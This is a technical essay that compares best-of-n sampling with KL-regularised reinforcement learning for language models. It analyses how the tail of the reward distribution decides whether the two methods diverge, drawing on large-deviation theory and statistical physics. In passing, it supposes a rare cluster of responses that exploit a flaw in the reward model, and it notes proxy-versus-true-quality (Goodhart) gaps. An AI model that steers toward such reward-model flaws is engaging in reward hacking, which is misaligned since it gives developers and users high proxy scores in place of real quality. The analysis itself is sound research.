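# Estimating reward tails to predict when best-of-n and KL-regularised reinforcement learning diverge

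## Two ways of optimising a policy against a reward, and what it means for them to diverge

Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularised reinforcement learning are two standard ways of making a language model produce responses that people prefer. Both need a model that already writes fluent text and a reward model that gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. The reward model is usually a second language model trained on human comparisons. In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses from the first model and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the first model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

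Best-of-n is much simpler than KL-regularised reinforcement learning, yet it often performs as well or better. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) sets out to explain this pattern. Whether the two methods match for a given model and reward depends on how quickly high scores become rare among the starting model's responses. Sampling from that model before optimisation can give some information about this rarity, so it might also help predict when the two methods diverge.

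For a given prompt, the starting model, or base policy, gives each possible response y a probability π₀(y), and the reward model gives it a score r(y). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here the action is a piece of text. The scores of responses drawn from the base policy form the reward distribution for that prompt, and this distribution differs between prompts. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores to make the base policy's average zero.

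The usual measure of how far an optimised policy π has moved from the original policy π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every response π gives is 148 times more likely under π than under π₀, the KL divergence is log 148, or about 5 nats.

### Keeping only the best outputs

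The simplest way to optimise is to discard everything that scores at or below some level t. Call this thresholding. Write S(t) for the probability that a base-policy response scores above t; this is the tail function. Thresholding multiplies the probability of each surviving response by 1/S(t) and sets the rest to zero. The log-ratio inside the KL therefore takes the same value, log(1/S(t)), for every response that remains, and the average is exactly

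KL = −log S(t) = I(t).

I(t) is the smallest KL divergence from the base policy that a policy can have if it always scores above t. Keeping only the base policy's responses that score above t achieves this minimum. If those are the top 1% of responses, I(t) is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, whatever their scores are.

We can sample from the thresholded policy by drawing responses from the base policy until one has a reward above t. This is the simplest form of rejection sampling, and it takes 1/S(t) draws on average. The term is also used more loosely. Gao and colleagues use it as another name for best-of-n, while *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) lists it among the techniques for approximating any reweighted version of the base policy.

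Best-of-n is a threshold with a blurred edge. Suppose that no two responses tie and that the reward distribution is continuous. Let u be the fraction of base-policy responses that score below y. For y to win, the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n·uⁿ⁻¹. That factor is close to n at the very top, about n/e for a response at the edge of the top 1/n, and negligible well below. The KL is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over winning responses. The average of log u for the largest of n uniform draws is −1/n, and so

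KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This KL divergence is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Thresholding at the top 1/n gives a KL divergence of log n, which is almost one nat more once n is large. Because the KL divergence grows so slowly with n, reaching 20 nats would take an n of about 1.3 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a direct comparison of the two methods is only practical at modest KL.

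Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many outputs, though many researchers had used it as though it always held. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most return the good one every time, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely. If no single output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.02 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Long free-form answers probably meet this condition, unlike one-word answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound beyond finite sets of outputs and gave conditions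 under which the formula is exact, chiefly that the reward is continuous and differs for every response.

### Reweighting every output

KL-regularised reinforcement learning starts from an explicit objective. The developer picks a penalty weight β, the KL coefficient, and seeks the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π[r] is the mean reward under π. Write λ = 1/β, and let M(λ) be the base-policy average of exp(λr), which statisticians call the moment generating function, or MGF. If M(λ) is finite, one can define a new policy

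π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / M(λ).

This is tilting. No response disappears; each extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e^λ. To see that the tilted policy solves the problem, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log M(λ). Put that into J. The π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log M(λ) − β · KL(π‖π_λ).

KL is never negative and equals zero only for identical distributions, so π_λ is the unique best policy. If M(λ) is infinite there is no best policy, and J can rise without limit. Yang and colleagues prove the matching result for a fixed KL budget: the policy with the highest mean reward at that KL is again a tilt. (Notation varies between papers. Beirami and colleagues use β as here, but Mroueh's β is the λ of this section, and several other authors write λ for what is here β.)

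Tilting doesn't require training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a scheme that draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr). As n grows, the result converges to the tilt, with a KL error that shrinks like 1/n. The constant can be large, though. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound on this error is sinh²(λ/2)/n, which at λ = 10 takes about 5,500 draws to reach one nat.

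Conversely, training may not end at the tilt, which is the exact optimum of one objective. A real run may stop early, get stuck, or optimise a different objective. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces expected reward with an objective built from the probabilities of exceeding many reward levels, and the gradient of that objective is a weighted mixture of best-of-k gradients. Such a method is reinforcement learning, but its target isn't the tilt, so a prediction about tilting would not carry over to it.

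### Heavy tails, and some traps in the vocabulary

Thresholding and best-of-n depend only on how the reward model ranks responses, while tilting depends on the scores themselves. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, replacing every score r with exp(r) leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same responses at the same KL. But the new scores follow a lognormal distribution, whose MGF is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted policy no longer exists.

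A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if its MGF is infinite at every positive λ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a nearly identical definition, in which S(t) multiplied by any growing exponential must tend to infinity. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of the form exp(−t^θ), up to scale, where θ is 2 for normal-like tails and 1 for exponential ones. Tails that actually decay at this rate with θ below 1 are heavy. The exponential tail is the borderline case. If S(t) = exp(−t), then M(λ) = 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1 and is infinite from 1 upwards, so the distribution isn't heavy-tailed but has no tilt for any β of 1 or less.

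Hsu and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Such a reward has a finite MGF everywhere, and high scores under it are common, so their results don't apply to heavy tails in the sense used here.

Because I(t) = −log S(t), log S is concave exactly when I is convex, and the two descriptions are easy to confuse because both are in use. Probabilists speak of convex rate functions, which correspond to I, while physicists speak of concave entropies, which correspond to log S. A tail is log-concave when log S is concave, so that each further unit of reward requires at least as much additional KL as the one before. A normal distribution has a log-concave tail, with I(t) growing roughly like t²/2. For S(t) = exp(−√t), I(t) is √t, and each further unit requires less additional KL than the last. Much of the theory of whether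 thresholding and tilting agree depends on whether the tail is log-concave.

### Agreement in reward, in distribution and in quality

"The two methods give similar results" can mean at least three things, and they can come apart.

The two policies agree in reward if they have nearly the same mean score at equal KL. The tilt has the highest mean score possible at its KL, so best-of-n can only match it or fall short. Coarse steps in the reward distribution can cause a shortfall even without a tail. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs, of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and reward 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, in which ordinary best-of-n stays clearly below the optimum until n is around 50.

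Agreement in distribution is stricter than agreement in mean reward, because the spread of rewards should match too. Yang and colleagues show that if a policy's KL from the reference model is no larger than the tilt's, and its mean reward falls short of the tilt's by ε, then its KL from the tilt is at most λε. A small enough shortfall therefore forces the distributions together, but λ can be large, and the shortfall must then be very small. An example with a standard normal reward shows how loose the connection can be. Best-of-1,000 has KL 5.91 and a mean reward of 3.24. The tilt with the same KL has λ = 3.44 and a mean of 3.44, so the shortfall is about 6%. The KL between the two policies is 3.44 × 0.20, or roughly 0.7 nats. That is small compared with 5.91, yet the tilted rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and those of best-of-1,000 about 0.35. A user who reads one response at a time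 would notice the difference, because about one tilted response in six scores below 2.44 and best-of-1,000 almost never returns one that low.

*Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles* (2014) draws similar distinctions in statistical physics. It compares fixing a system's energy with weighting its states exponentially by energy, and treats equivalence separately for thermodynamic potentials, large-scale states and whole probability distributions.

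Agreement in quality has no counterpart in physics. The learned score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so two policies with equal proxy reward can differ in true quality. Gao and colleagues could measure this because they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxies on its labels. Their reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods differed greatly at equal KL. They looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. These results are weak evidence about tilting, because most of the training runs had no penalty for KL from the starting model, and a policy can also drift in ways that raise KL without raising reward. They do show that one kind of agreement can fail while another roughly holds.

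Predicting divergence means drawing responses from the base policy, scoring them, estimating the tail of the reward distribution, and forecasting how closely best-of-n and the tilt will agree in each sense. Ten thousand samples reach tail probabilities of about one in ten thousand, a negative log probability of 9.2 nats, and any estimate further out is extrapolation. Forecasting quality also requires knowing something about the errors in the proxy scores, which a sample of those scores can't reveal. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as true utility plus error and argue that a light-tailed proxy strongly suggests light-tailed error. This is plausible, but it is an added assumption.

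Averaging over prompts complicates the comparison further, because two policies with equal average KL may have very different KLs on any particular prompt. Best-of-n has nearly the same KL on every prompt, while tilting at a fixed β changes the policy a lot on prompts where scores vary widely and very little where they are close together.

### If every reward is bounded, can any be heavy-tailed?

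One objection to this is that no reward on real text can be heavy-tailed, because language models have a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length. With 50,000 tokens and responses of exactly 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible strings, and one of them has the highest score, r_max. The MGF M(λ) can never exceed exp(λ·r_max), so it is always finite and the tilt always exists.

This is mathematically correct, and Kwa and colleagues concede it. Mroueh calls the assumption of bounded rewards unrealistic because a typical reward model ends in a linear layer, with nothing to cap its output. The two positions are compatible because the architecture sets no limit in advance, but a finite set of strings still has a maximum reward. That maximum may be too high to matter in practice, so Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and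 a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

Capping the reward makes the MGF finite, so the tilt exists for every β, but the tilted policy can then depend heavily on where the cap is, which no feasible sample from the base policy could reveal. Suppose S(t) = exp(−√t), with the distribution cut off at a maximum reward of 10,000. Scores near the maximum have a base probability of around e⁻¹⁰⁰. Lowering β from 105 to 95 raises the tilt's KL from under 1 nat to about 97, because the exponential weight on those scores becomes large enough to outweigh their low probability. The maximum also matters at a fixed KL of 5 nats. Thresholding keeps the responses that score above 25 and achieves a mean reward of 37, while the tilt achieves a mean of around 500 by moving about one response in twenty to the maximum and leaving the rest of the distribution almost unchanged.

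## Theory: how the shape of the tail decides whether the two agree

Thresholding, best-of-n and tilting all multiply the probability of a response by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probability under each method. The resulting policies can therefore differ only in how they spread probability over rewards, and the KL divergence between two of them equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. This lets us ignore the text and compare one-dimensional distributions. The physicist Hugo Touchette uses the same fact about relative probabilities in *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles*, where a system weighted exponentially by its energy is an exact mixture of systems with fixed energies.

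The log-ratio of the tilted policy to the base policy is λr − log M(λ). If a policy π has the same mean reward m as the tilt, the average of this log-ratio under π is λm − log M(λ), which is also the tilt's own KL from the base policy. Subtracting gives

KL(π‖π_λ) = KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π_λ‖π₀).

So if a policy reaches some mean reward at a KL divergence of 9 nats and the tilt reaches the same mean at 7, the two are 2 nats apart, and no other tilt is closer to that policy. Applying these formulas to four made-up reward distributions shows how much the comparison depends on the tail.

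### A normal tail

Suppose the rewards for a prompt follow a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the density exp(−r²/2) by exp(λr) gives exp(−(r − λ)²/2) times a constant, so tilting shifts the distribution up by λ without changing its width. The KL is λ²/2. If the KL is limited to 8 nats, λ is at most 4 (a KL coefficient β of 0.25), which gives a mean reward of 4.00.

Thresholding with the same 8 nats keeps a fraction e⁻⁸ of responses, about one in 3,000. These responses score above 3.40, with a mean of 3.66. Best-of-n has a KL of 8 nats at n ≈ 8,100, where its mean is about 3.80, so its gradual cutoff recovers some of the difference.

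The mean rewards are fairly close, but the standard deviation is 1 for tilted rewards and 0.24 for thresholded ones. Every thresholded response scores above 3.40, while 27% of tilted responses score below it. The tilt with a mean of 3.66 has a KL divergence of only 6.69 nats, so by the identity above, the thresholded policy is 1.3 nats from its closest tilt.

With a larger budget the means converge. At 50 nats they are 10.00 and 9.78, and the shortfall has dropped from 8.5% to about 2%. But the distance between the thresholded policy and its closest tilt has grown from 1.3 nats to 2.2. It keeps growing, roughly like log t, but increasingly slowly relative to the KL. For a normal tail, then, the two methods give the same mean reward to leading order, but their distributions remain different.

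### An exponential tail

Now let S(t) = exp(−t), so that I(t) = t and each extra point of reward takes exactly one more nat. Thresholding at 8 nats keeps scores above 8. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, these scores follow the base distribution shifted up by 8, with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.

Tilting stretches an exponential distribution, whereas it shifts a normal one. The tilted density is proportional to exp(−(1 − λ)r), which is an exponential with mean m = 1/(1 − λ), and its KL from the original distribution is m − 1 − log m. A KL of 8 nats gives m = 11.4. Half of the tilted responses then score below 8, and one in twenty scores above 34. The KL of the thresholded policy from its closest tilt is log 9, or 2.2 nats. Best-of-8,100 reaches a mean of 9.6, which is much closer to the mean under thresholding than to the mean under tilting.

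The shortfall in mean reward is 21% here, and it also shrinks as the budget grows, to 7% at 50 nats. So the two methods still converge in mean reward when the tail is exponential, but much more slowly.

The KL coefficient β is a more serious problem. A KL of 8 nats corresponds to β = 1.10. At β = 1.02 the tilt's KL is 46 nats, and for β ≤ 1 no tilt exists. A developer can always find a tilt that meets a fixed KL budget, but if they fix β in advance, lowering it by 2% might take them from a very large KL to an objective with no optimum.

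### A tail heavier than exponential

For the tail S(t) = exp(−√t), thresholding still works. A budget of k nats keeps the scores above k², whose mean is k² + 2k + 2. With eight nats, the threshold is 64 and the mean reward is 82, compared with 2 under the base policy. Best-of-n also works. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the tail is no heavier than exp(−t^θ), up to scale, the expected best of n draws grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Here θ is 1/2, and the growth is like (log n)².

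Tilting has no solution for any β, because λr eventually overtakes √r however small λ is. Fixing the KL doesn't help this time. Consider a policy that matches the base policy except that it draws one response in 10,000 from those scoring above a million. Its mean reward is above 100. Scores above a million have a base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the log-ratio on those rare responses is about 991, but they are so rare that the total KL is only about 0.1 nats. Using even higher scores reduces the KL further. Adding 100 to the mean with scores near t takes a probability of about 100/t, and the log-ratio on those responses is about √t, so the KL is about 100/√t, which approaches zero as t grows.

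Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed reward distribution, a policy can reach any mean reward, however high, at any KL, however small. They also prove that with a light tail, a bounded KL implies a bounded mean reward, and the gain over the base policy vanishes as the KL goes to zero.

A version of the same trick uses best-of-n itself. The policy runs best-of-n on a fraction c/log n of requests and returns an ordinary response to the rest. The KL of a mixture is at most the average of its parts' KLs, so the policy's KL stays below c for every n, while its mean reward grows like c·log n. Zhang and colleagues build a randomised selector of this kind to show that an information measure based on KL can stay bounded while the selected reward diverges. A policy that uses best-of-n rarely, with a very large n, gets more reward per nat than one that uses it every time with a moderate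 n.

A cap on the reward restores the tilt. One at 400 removes only about two base-policy responses in a billion. To reach a mean reward of 100 under it:

- Thresholding keeps the scores above 80 and costs 8.95 nats.
- Tilting costs 4.26 nats, at β ≈ 21. About 23% of its responses score above 300, and half of them score below 2.3.

We can get close to the tilt's figure by hand with a policy that follows the base policy with probability 3/4 and otherwise draws from scores above 361. Thresholding at 361 would give a KL of k = 19.46 nats. A mixture that draws from such a rare group with probability α has a KL of αk + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α). With α = 1/4 this is 4.86 − 0.56 = 4.3 nats, and the mean reward is 96.

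The two policies with mean 100 are 4.7 nats apart, which is more than the tilt's KL. Raising the cap to 1,600 reduces the KL required for the tilt to reach a mean of 100 to about 2.2 nats, while thresholding still requires 8.95 nats.

### A rare second bump

A reward distribution can have very thin tails and still separate the two methods. Let the rewards be standard normal, except that with probability e⁻²⁰, about one in 485 million, a response belongs to a second group whose scores are normal around 20 with standard deviation 1. These might be responses that exploit some flaw in the reward model. The MGF is finite everywhere:

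M(λ) ≈ exp(λ²/2) · (1 + exp(20λ − 20)).

Tilting shifts each bump up by λ and changes their relative weights. The odds that a tilted response belongs to the second bump are exp(20λ − 20), which is tiny when λ is well below 1 and huge when λ is well above 1.

| KL coefficient β | Share from second bump | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 11.0 | 9.8 |
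| 0.8 | 99% | 21.1 | 20.6 |

As β falls from 1.2 to 0.8, the policy's probability shifts from one bump to the other. In between, the policy is a mixture of the two, and at no point does its typical response score around 10. At β = 1 the mean score is 11, but almost no individual response scores close to that.

By contrast, thresholding at 9.8 nats keeps only scores above 3.87 and gives a mean of 4.1. Fewer than one in 25,000 of the samples it keeps come from the second bump. That share is roughly exp(KL − 20) until the KL gets close to 20 nats, so the second bump contributes little until the last two or three nats, when it comes to dominate. Thresholding needs about 19 nats to match the tilt's mean of 11.

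A million samples from this base policy would almost certainly contain no response from the second bump. They would look normally distributed, and the earlier calculation predicts close agreement for a normal distribution.

### Why tilting depends only on the convex hull of the tail cost

The heavy tail and the second bump cause trouble for the same reason. Pick any level t. Responses above t contribute at least S(t)·exp(λt) to the average M(λ), so M(λ) can't be smaller than that. Taking logarithms,

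I(t) ≥ λt − log M(λ) for every λ ≥ 0.

Let K(m) be the lowest KL of any policy with mean reward m. When m is above the base policy's mean reward, K(m) is the maximum of λm − log M(λ) over all λ, and the tilt attains this KL. The inequality then gives K(t) ≤ I(t). K is also convex, because λt − log M(λ) is a straight line in t for each λ, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is always convex.

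K can't rise above the convex hull, or convex envelope, of I, which is the highest convex curve that fits under I. Like a string pulled tight beneath the graph, this curve follows I where I is convex and runs straight across wherever I bulges upwards.

It also can't fall far below it. M(λ) is an average of exponentials, so its largest term dominates. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Laplace approximation and notes that its error grows more slowly than the exponent. The approximation gives log M(λ) ≈ max over t of λt − I(t). A point on a bulge never supplies this maximum, because at every λ one end of the string gives at least as large a value. Tilting therefore doesn't depend on how far the tail rises above the hull. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) states more generally that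 functions with the same convex hull have the same generating function, so nobody can recover the bulge from M.

At ordinary KLs the approximation leaves an error of one or two nats, which the examples let us see.

| Reward distribution and level t | Tail cost I(t) | Convex hull at t | Tilt's KL for mean t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, t = 4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| exp(−√t) capped at 400, t = 100 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
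| Normal with second bump, t = 6 | 19.6 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

In every row, the tilt needs slightly less KL divergence than the hull value. The rows differ in how far the hull lies below I, which is zero for the normal tail, 4.6 nats for the capped one and 13 nats for the second bump. A bulge of I above the hull would be hard to notice in practice if it were much smaller than the usual error. This is fortunate because, for any reward that takes only a few distinct values, I is a step function with small bulges throughout.

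The slope of the straight section gives the tilt strength at which the jump happens. In the two-bump example, the string touches the graph at 0.3 and 20.3 and rises 20 nats between them, so its slope is 1 and the policy changes bumps at λ = 1. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* illustrates this with an example due to Ioffe, in which two equally likely normal bumps sit at −1 and 1 and become narrower as a parameter n grows. The hull has zero slope between the bumps, so the generating function has a kink at λ = 0, which becomes a true corner only as n goes to infinity. With a fixed distribution, the jump is spread over a range of β, from about 1.2 to 0.8 in the two-bump example.

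For the uncapped tail exp(−√t), the negative log of the tail probability is √t. Its slope falls towards zero as t grows, so its convex hull, the highest convex curve that fits beneath it, is the horizontal line at zero. This means that a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, which agrees with what Kwa and colleagues prove.

The two things to check in a tail are therefore whether M(λ) is infinite at the λ in use and whether I has a bulge of more than a few nats. Either can occur without the other. The second-bump example has a finite MGF at every λ but a very large bulge, while the exponential tail has no bulge, since a straight line is convex, but its MGF is infinite from λ = 1. The two coincide only in the extreme case where the MGF is infinite at every positive λ. Such a tail can't have a convex tail cost, because a convex cost that rises at all must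 eventually rise at least in proportion to t, which keeps M(λ) finite for small λ.

Even knowing M exactly wouldn't determine whether the two methods agree when the tail looks exponential. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* gives an example whose generating function is finite below λ = 1 and infinite above. The rate function, which corresponds to I here, could continue as a straight line beyond the point corresponding to λ = 1 or bulge above that line without changing the generating function.

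### The same problem in statistical physics

Physicists studied this question long before language models existed. In the microcanonical ensemble, a system has a fixed energy and all its states are equally likely. In the canonical ensemble, each state has the weight exp(−β × energy), where β is here the inverse temperature. If we treat reward as negative energy and λ as inverse temperature, tilting gives the canonical ensemble and conditioning on a score gives the microcanonical ensemble, whose entropy corresponds to −I. Textbooks often use the canonical ensemble in place of the microcanonical one because it is easier to calculate with, and assume that the answers agree.

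Ellis, Haven and Turkington worked out exactly when this is allowed in *Large Deviation Principles and Complete Equivalence and Nonequivalence Results*, while studying models of turbulent fluids, for which the usual assumption often fails. An equilibrium state is a large-scale pattern that an ensemble makes overwhelmingly likely as the system grows. Every equilibrium state of the canonical ensemble is also one of the microcanonical ensemble at some energy. In the other direction, some temperature reproduces the microcanonical states at any energy where the entropy touches its concave hull, but no temperature reproduces any of them where the entropy lies below the hull.

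They also distinguish full from partial equivalence. Equivalence is full if a straight line touches the entropy curve at a single point, in which case the canonical ensemble at that temperature has the same equilibrium states as the microcanonical one. It is partial if the line touches at several points, in which case the canonical ensemble mixes states from several energies. In the two-bump example, the policy at β = 1 is such a mixture.

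Touchette later extended the equivalence result to any classical system of many particles for which these limits exist. As the temperature changes smoothly, the canonical energy jumps over the whole non-concave interval. This jump is a first-order phase transition, as when water boils, and its size is the latent heat. Short-range forces give concave entropies, so the problem doesn't come up in most everyday materials. Touchette describes gravitating particles, which interact at long range, as historically the most important exception.

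The infinite MGF also has a counterpart in physics. Ellis and colleagues mention a model of waves governed by the nonlinear Schrödinger equation in which the canonical ensemble doesn't exist because its normalising sum diverges. Fixing the conserved quantities still works in that model, just as thresholding works for exp(−√t).

There are two reasons to be careful in carrying these theorems over to rewards. First, they describe a limit in which the number of particles goes to infinity and entropy grows in proportion to it. Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier criterion that counts two ensembles as equivalent when their relative entropy per particle vanishes. By an analogous standard the normal tail passes, because 2.2 nats out of 50 is a smaller fraction than 1.3 out of 8, even though the two policies are moving apart. A single prompt's reward distribution has no particle number to send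 to infinity. (Yang and colleagues supply one by letting the response length grow, under strong assumptions about the model.)

Second, the microcanonical ensemble holds energy within a thin shell, whereas thresholding keeps everything above t. This difference hardly matters when the tail cost is convex and steep, because the responses that thresholding keeps then mostly score just above t. In the normal example, their average excess is 0.26. The difference matters much more when t lies between two bumps. Conditioning on a score near 12 returns the few responses that score about 12, but thresholding at 12 returns the bump at 20. Thresholding therefore skips the gap, as tilting does, and the two differ in the number of nats at which they reach the upper bump.

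### Changing the reward's scale without changing its ranking

Thresholding and best-of-n use only the ranking of the scores, so they don't change if a developer replaces every score r with f(r), where f is strictly increasing. Tilting does change, as the tail cost shows. The probability of exceeding f(t) under the new scores equals the probability of exceeding t under the old ones, so points on the graph of I move sideways but keep their heights, which can create a bulge or flatten one.

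A linear change to the scores does not affect the tilt if the developer adjusts β to match, for example by doubling β when every score doubles. Doubling the scores at a fixed β strengthens the tilt, and with normal rewards it quadruples the KL.

Raising positive scores with a tail like exp(−t^θ) to the power a gives a tail like exp(−t^(θ/a)). Cubing a standard normal reward preserves every ranking but produces a tail with θ = 2/3, for which tilting has no solution at any β. Conversely, taking the square root of scores with tail exp(−√t) gives an exponential tail, and taking the fourth root gives one that falls like exp(−t²). Zhang and colleagues similarly note, as a heuristic, that variables in this family behave like powers of normal-like ones.

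A cap can similarly reduce the effect of a second bump. If we treat every score above 6 in the two-bump example as exactly 6, about three responses in a billion become tied, too few to noticeably affect best-of-n at any feasible n. With 9.8 nats, the tilt draws half of its responses from the second bump without the cap, but only about 4% with it. Its mean capped score is then 4.4, close to the 4.1 that thresholding achieves. The second bump is as likely as before under the base policy, but moving probability to it now raises the mean capped score much less.

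In physics, Costeniuc, Ellis and colleagues try a related repair in *Generalized canonical ensembles and ensemble equivalence*. They multiply the canonical weight by exp(−g), where g is a function of the energy. This replaces the entropy s with s − g, and if s − g is strictly concave everywhere, the two ensembles agree at every energy. The mathematical companion paper, *The generalized canonical ensemble and its universal equivalence with the microcanonical ensemble*, confirms that essentially all of the equivalence results still hold with s − g in place of s. The best-known choice is a quadratic g, which gives the Gaussian ensemble.

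We can try this on the tail exp(−√t) by weighting responses by exp(λr − r²/8). The total is now finite for every λ, and at λ = 16 the rewards centre near 64 with a standard deviation of about 2. That is close to conditioning on a score of 64, which an ordinary tilt can't do. But the new weight falls again above 64, so a response scoring 80 gets less weight than one scoring 64. This is fine for a physicist who wants to study one energy, but a developer who trusts the reward model's ranking would probably object.

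Replacing each reward with log u, where u is the fraction of base-policy responses that score lower, is an increasing transformation that removes the divergence entirely, at least for continuous rewards. The best-of-n factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to exp((n − 1)·log u), which is the tilt for the reward log u at a KL coefficient of 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning on that reward, whatever the tail of the original scores. The transformation compresses the top of the scale, so that a response at the edge of the top 1% gets −0.010, one at the edge of the top 0.1% gets −0.001, and no response gets more than zero. A developer who uses it needs to know u for every response and prompt, and finding u far into the tail requires estimating S(t) where samples are scarce.

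## Theory: limit theorems for language models and for true quality

The most general results on agreement concern long responses made of many small parts. Yang and colleagues model a response as m tokens drawn independently from one fixed distribution over a finite vocabulary. Each token has a bounded reward, and the response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. The budget is δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and best-of-n uses n = exp(mδ) draws.

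### What the theorem for independent tokens proves

The factor exp(λr) for a whole response is the product of the factors for its tokens, so the tilted policy also draws its tokens independently, each from the same tilted distribution. Best-of-n doesn't preserve independence. In an example with a three-token vocabulary and two-token responses, the highest-scoring token has probability 0.2 before selection. Under best-of-2, it fills each position 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, it would fill both 11.2% of the time, but it does so only 7.8% of the time.

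Even so, Yang and colleagues prove that, as m increases, the token frequencies in a best-of-n response converge to those of the tilted policy, the two policies' rewards per token converge to the same limit, and the KL divergence between the policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

Under that last result, the total divergence can still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m. With the normal tail in the previous section, for example, the distance between thresholding and its closest tilt keeps growing but is a shrinking fraction of the KL.

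Yang and colleagues also conjecture that the probability of an atypical average reward shrinks at the same exponential rate in m under best-of-n as under the tilt. As stated, this can't be right. The expected number of draws that beat a reward per token slightly below the typical one grows exponentially with m, so the probability that no draw beats it is doubly exponentially small. Under the tilt, the probability of scoring that low is only exponentially small. With a normal reward and a KL of 8 nats, a tilted response has a 2.3% chance of scoring two or more standard deviations below the tilt's mean, while a best-of-n response has a chance of about e⁻¹⁸⁶.

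### Extending the theorem to text with memory

Real tokens depend on the tokens before them. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) replaces the independent tokens with a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain must be able to get from any state to any other, must not cycle with a fixed period, and must start from its long-run distribution. The reward must be a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent states. Under these conditions the paper proves the same result, that the per-token KL between the policies goes to zero when n = exp(mδ).

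The proof rearranges the formula for J(π) from the first section:

KL(best-of-n‖tilt) = KL(best-of-n‖base) − λ · E[r] + log M(λ),

where E[r] is the mean reward under best-of-n. Per token, the KL from the base policy is at most δ. For a Markov chain, log M(λ)/m converges to the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, whose entries are the transition probabilities multiplied by exp(λ × reward). The best of exp(mδ) draws has a reward per token that converges to the tilt's, and the three terms then cancel.

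A language model with a fixed context window is formally a Markov chain, because a state can contain several recent tokens. The other conditions fit less well. The limit requires responses much longer than the window, but most are shorter. The end-of-text marker also breaks the requirement that every state can reach every other, because nothing follows it. Some rewards do add up locally, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar mention repetition penalties and some methods of controlling a text's attributes.

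They also find that, if rewards are continuous and never tie, the two policies are exactly equal for a single output only when the reward is a maximum value minus an exponentially distributed amount. Up to shift and scale, this is the reward log u from the previous section, where u is the fraction of responses that score lower. If there are instead d equally likely outputs, the policies still differ under the corresponding reward, with a divergence of about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

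This may explain a finding that Yang and colleagues call striking. They generated random base policies and random rewards over more than 1,000 outputs, and the KL between best-of-n and the tilt never exceeded 0.01 for n up to 1,000. Their rewards are logarithms of probabilities. If they obtained those probabilities by normalising uniform random numbers, the rewards would follow almost exactly the one distribution for which best-of-n and the tilt coincide, so the experiment would be weak evidence about other rewards.

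### Why adding up token rewards favours agreement

Best-of-n and KL-regularised reinforcement learning could diverge if the MGF is infinite or if the tail cost has a bulge. Bounded token rewards rule out an infinite MGF, and summing rewards over many tokens removes the bulge.

Let J(s) be the negative log-probability per token that the average reward exceeds s, when m is large. The average exceeds (a + b)/2 if the first half of the response averages above a and the second half above b. If the halves are independent, the negative log-probability of this is (J(a) + J(b))/2 per token. Other ways of exceeding (a + b)/2 can only add probability, so J((a + b)/2) is at most (J(a) + J(b))/2, which makes J convex. Even if the distribution of a single token's reward has two widely separated peaks, a response can reach an intermediate average by taking some tokens from each. If the whole response instead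 gets a single score with such a distribution, a policy can reach an intermediate average only by producing some responses from each peak.

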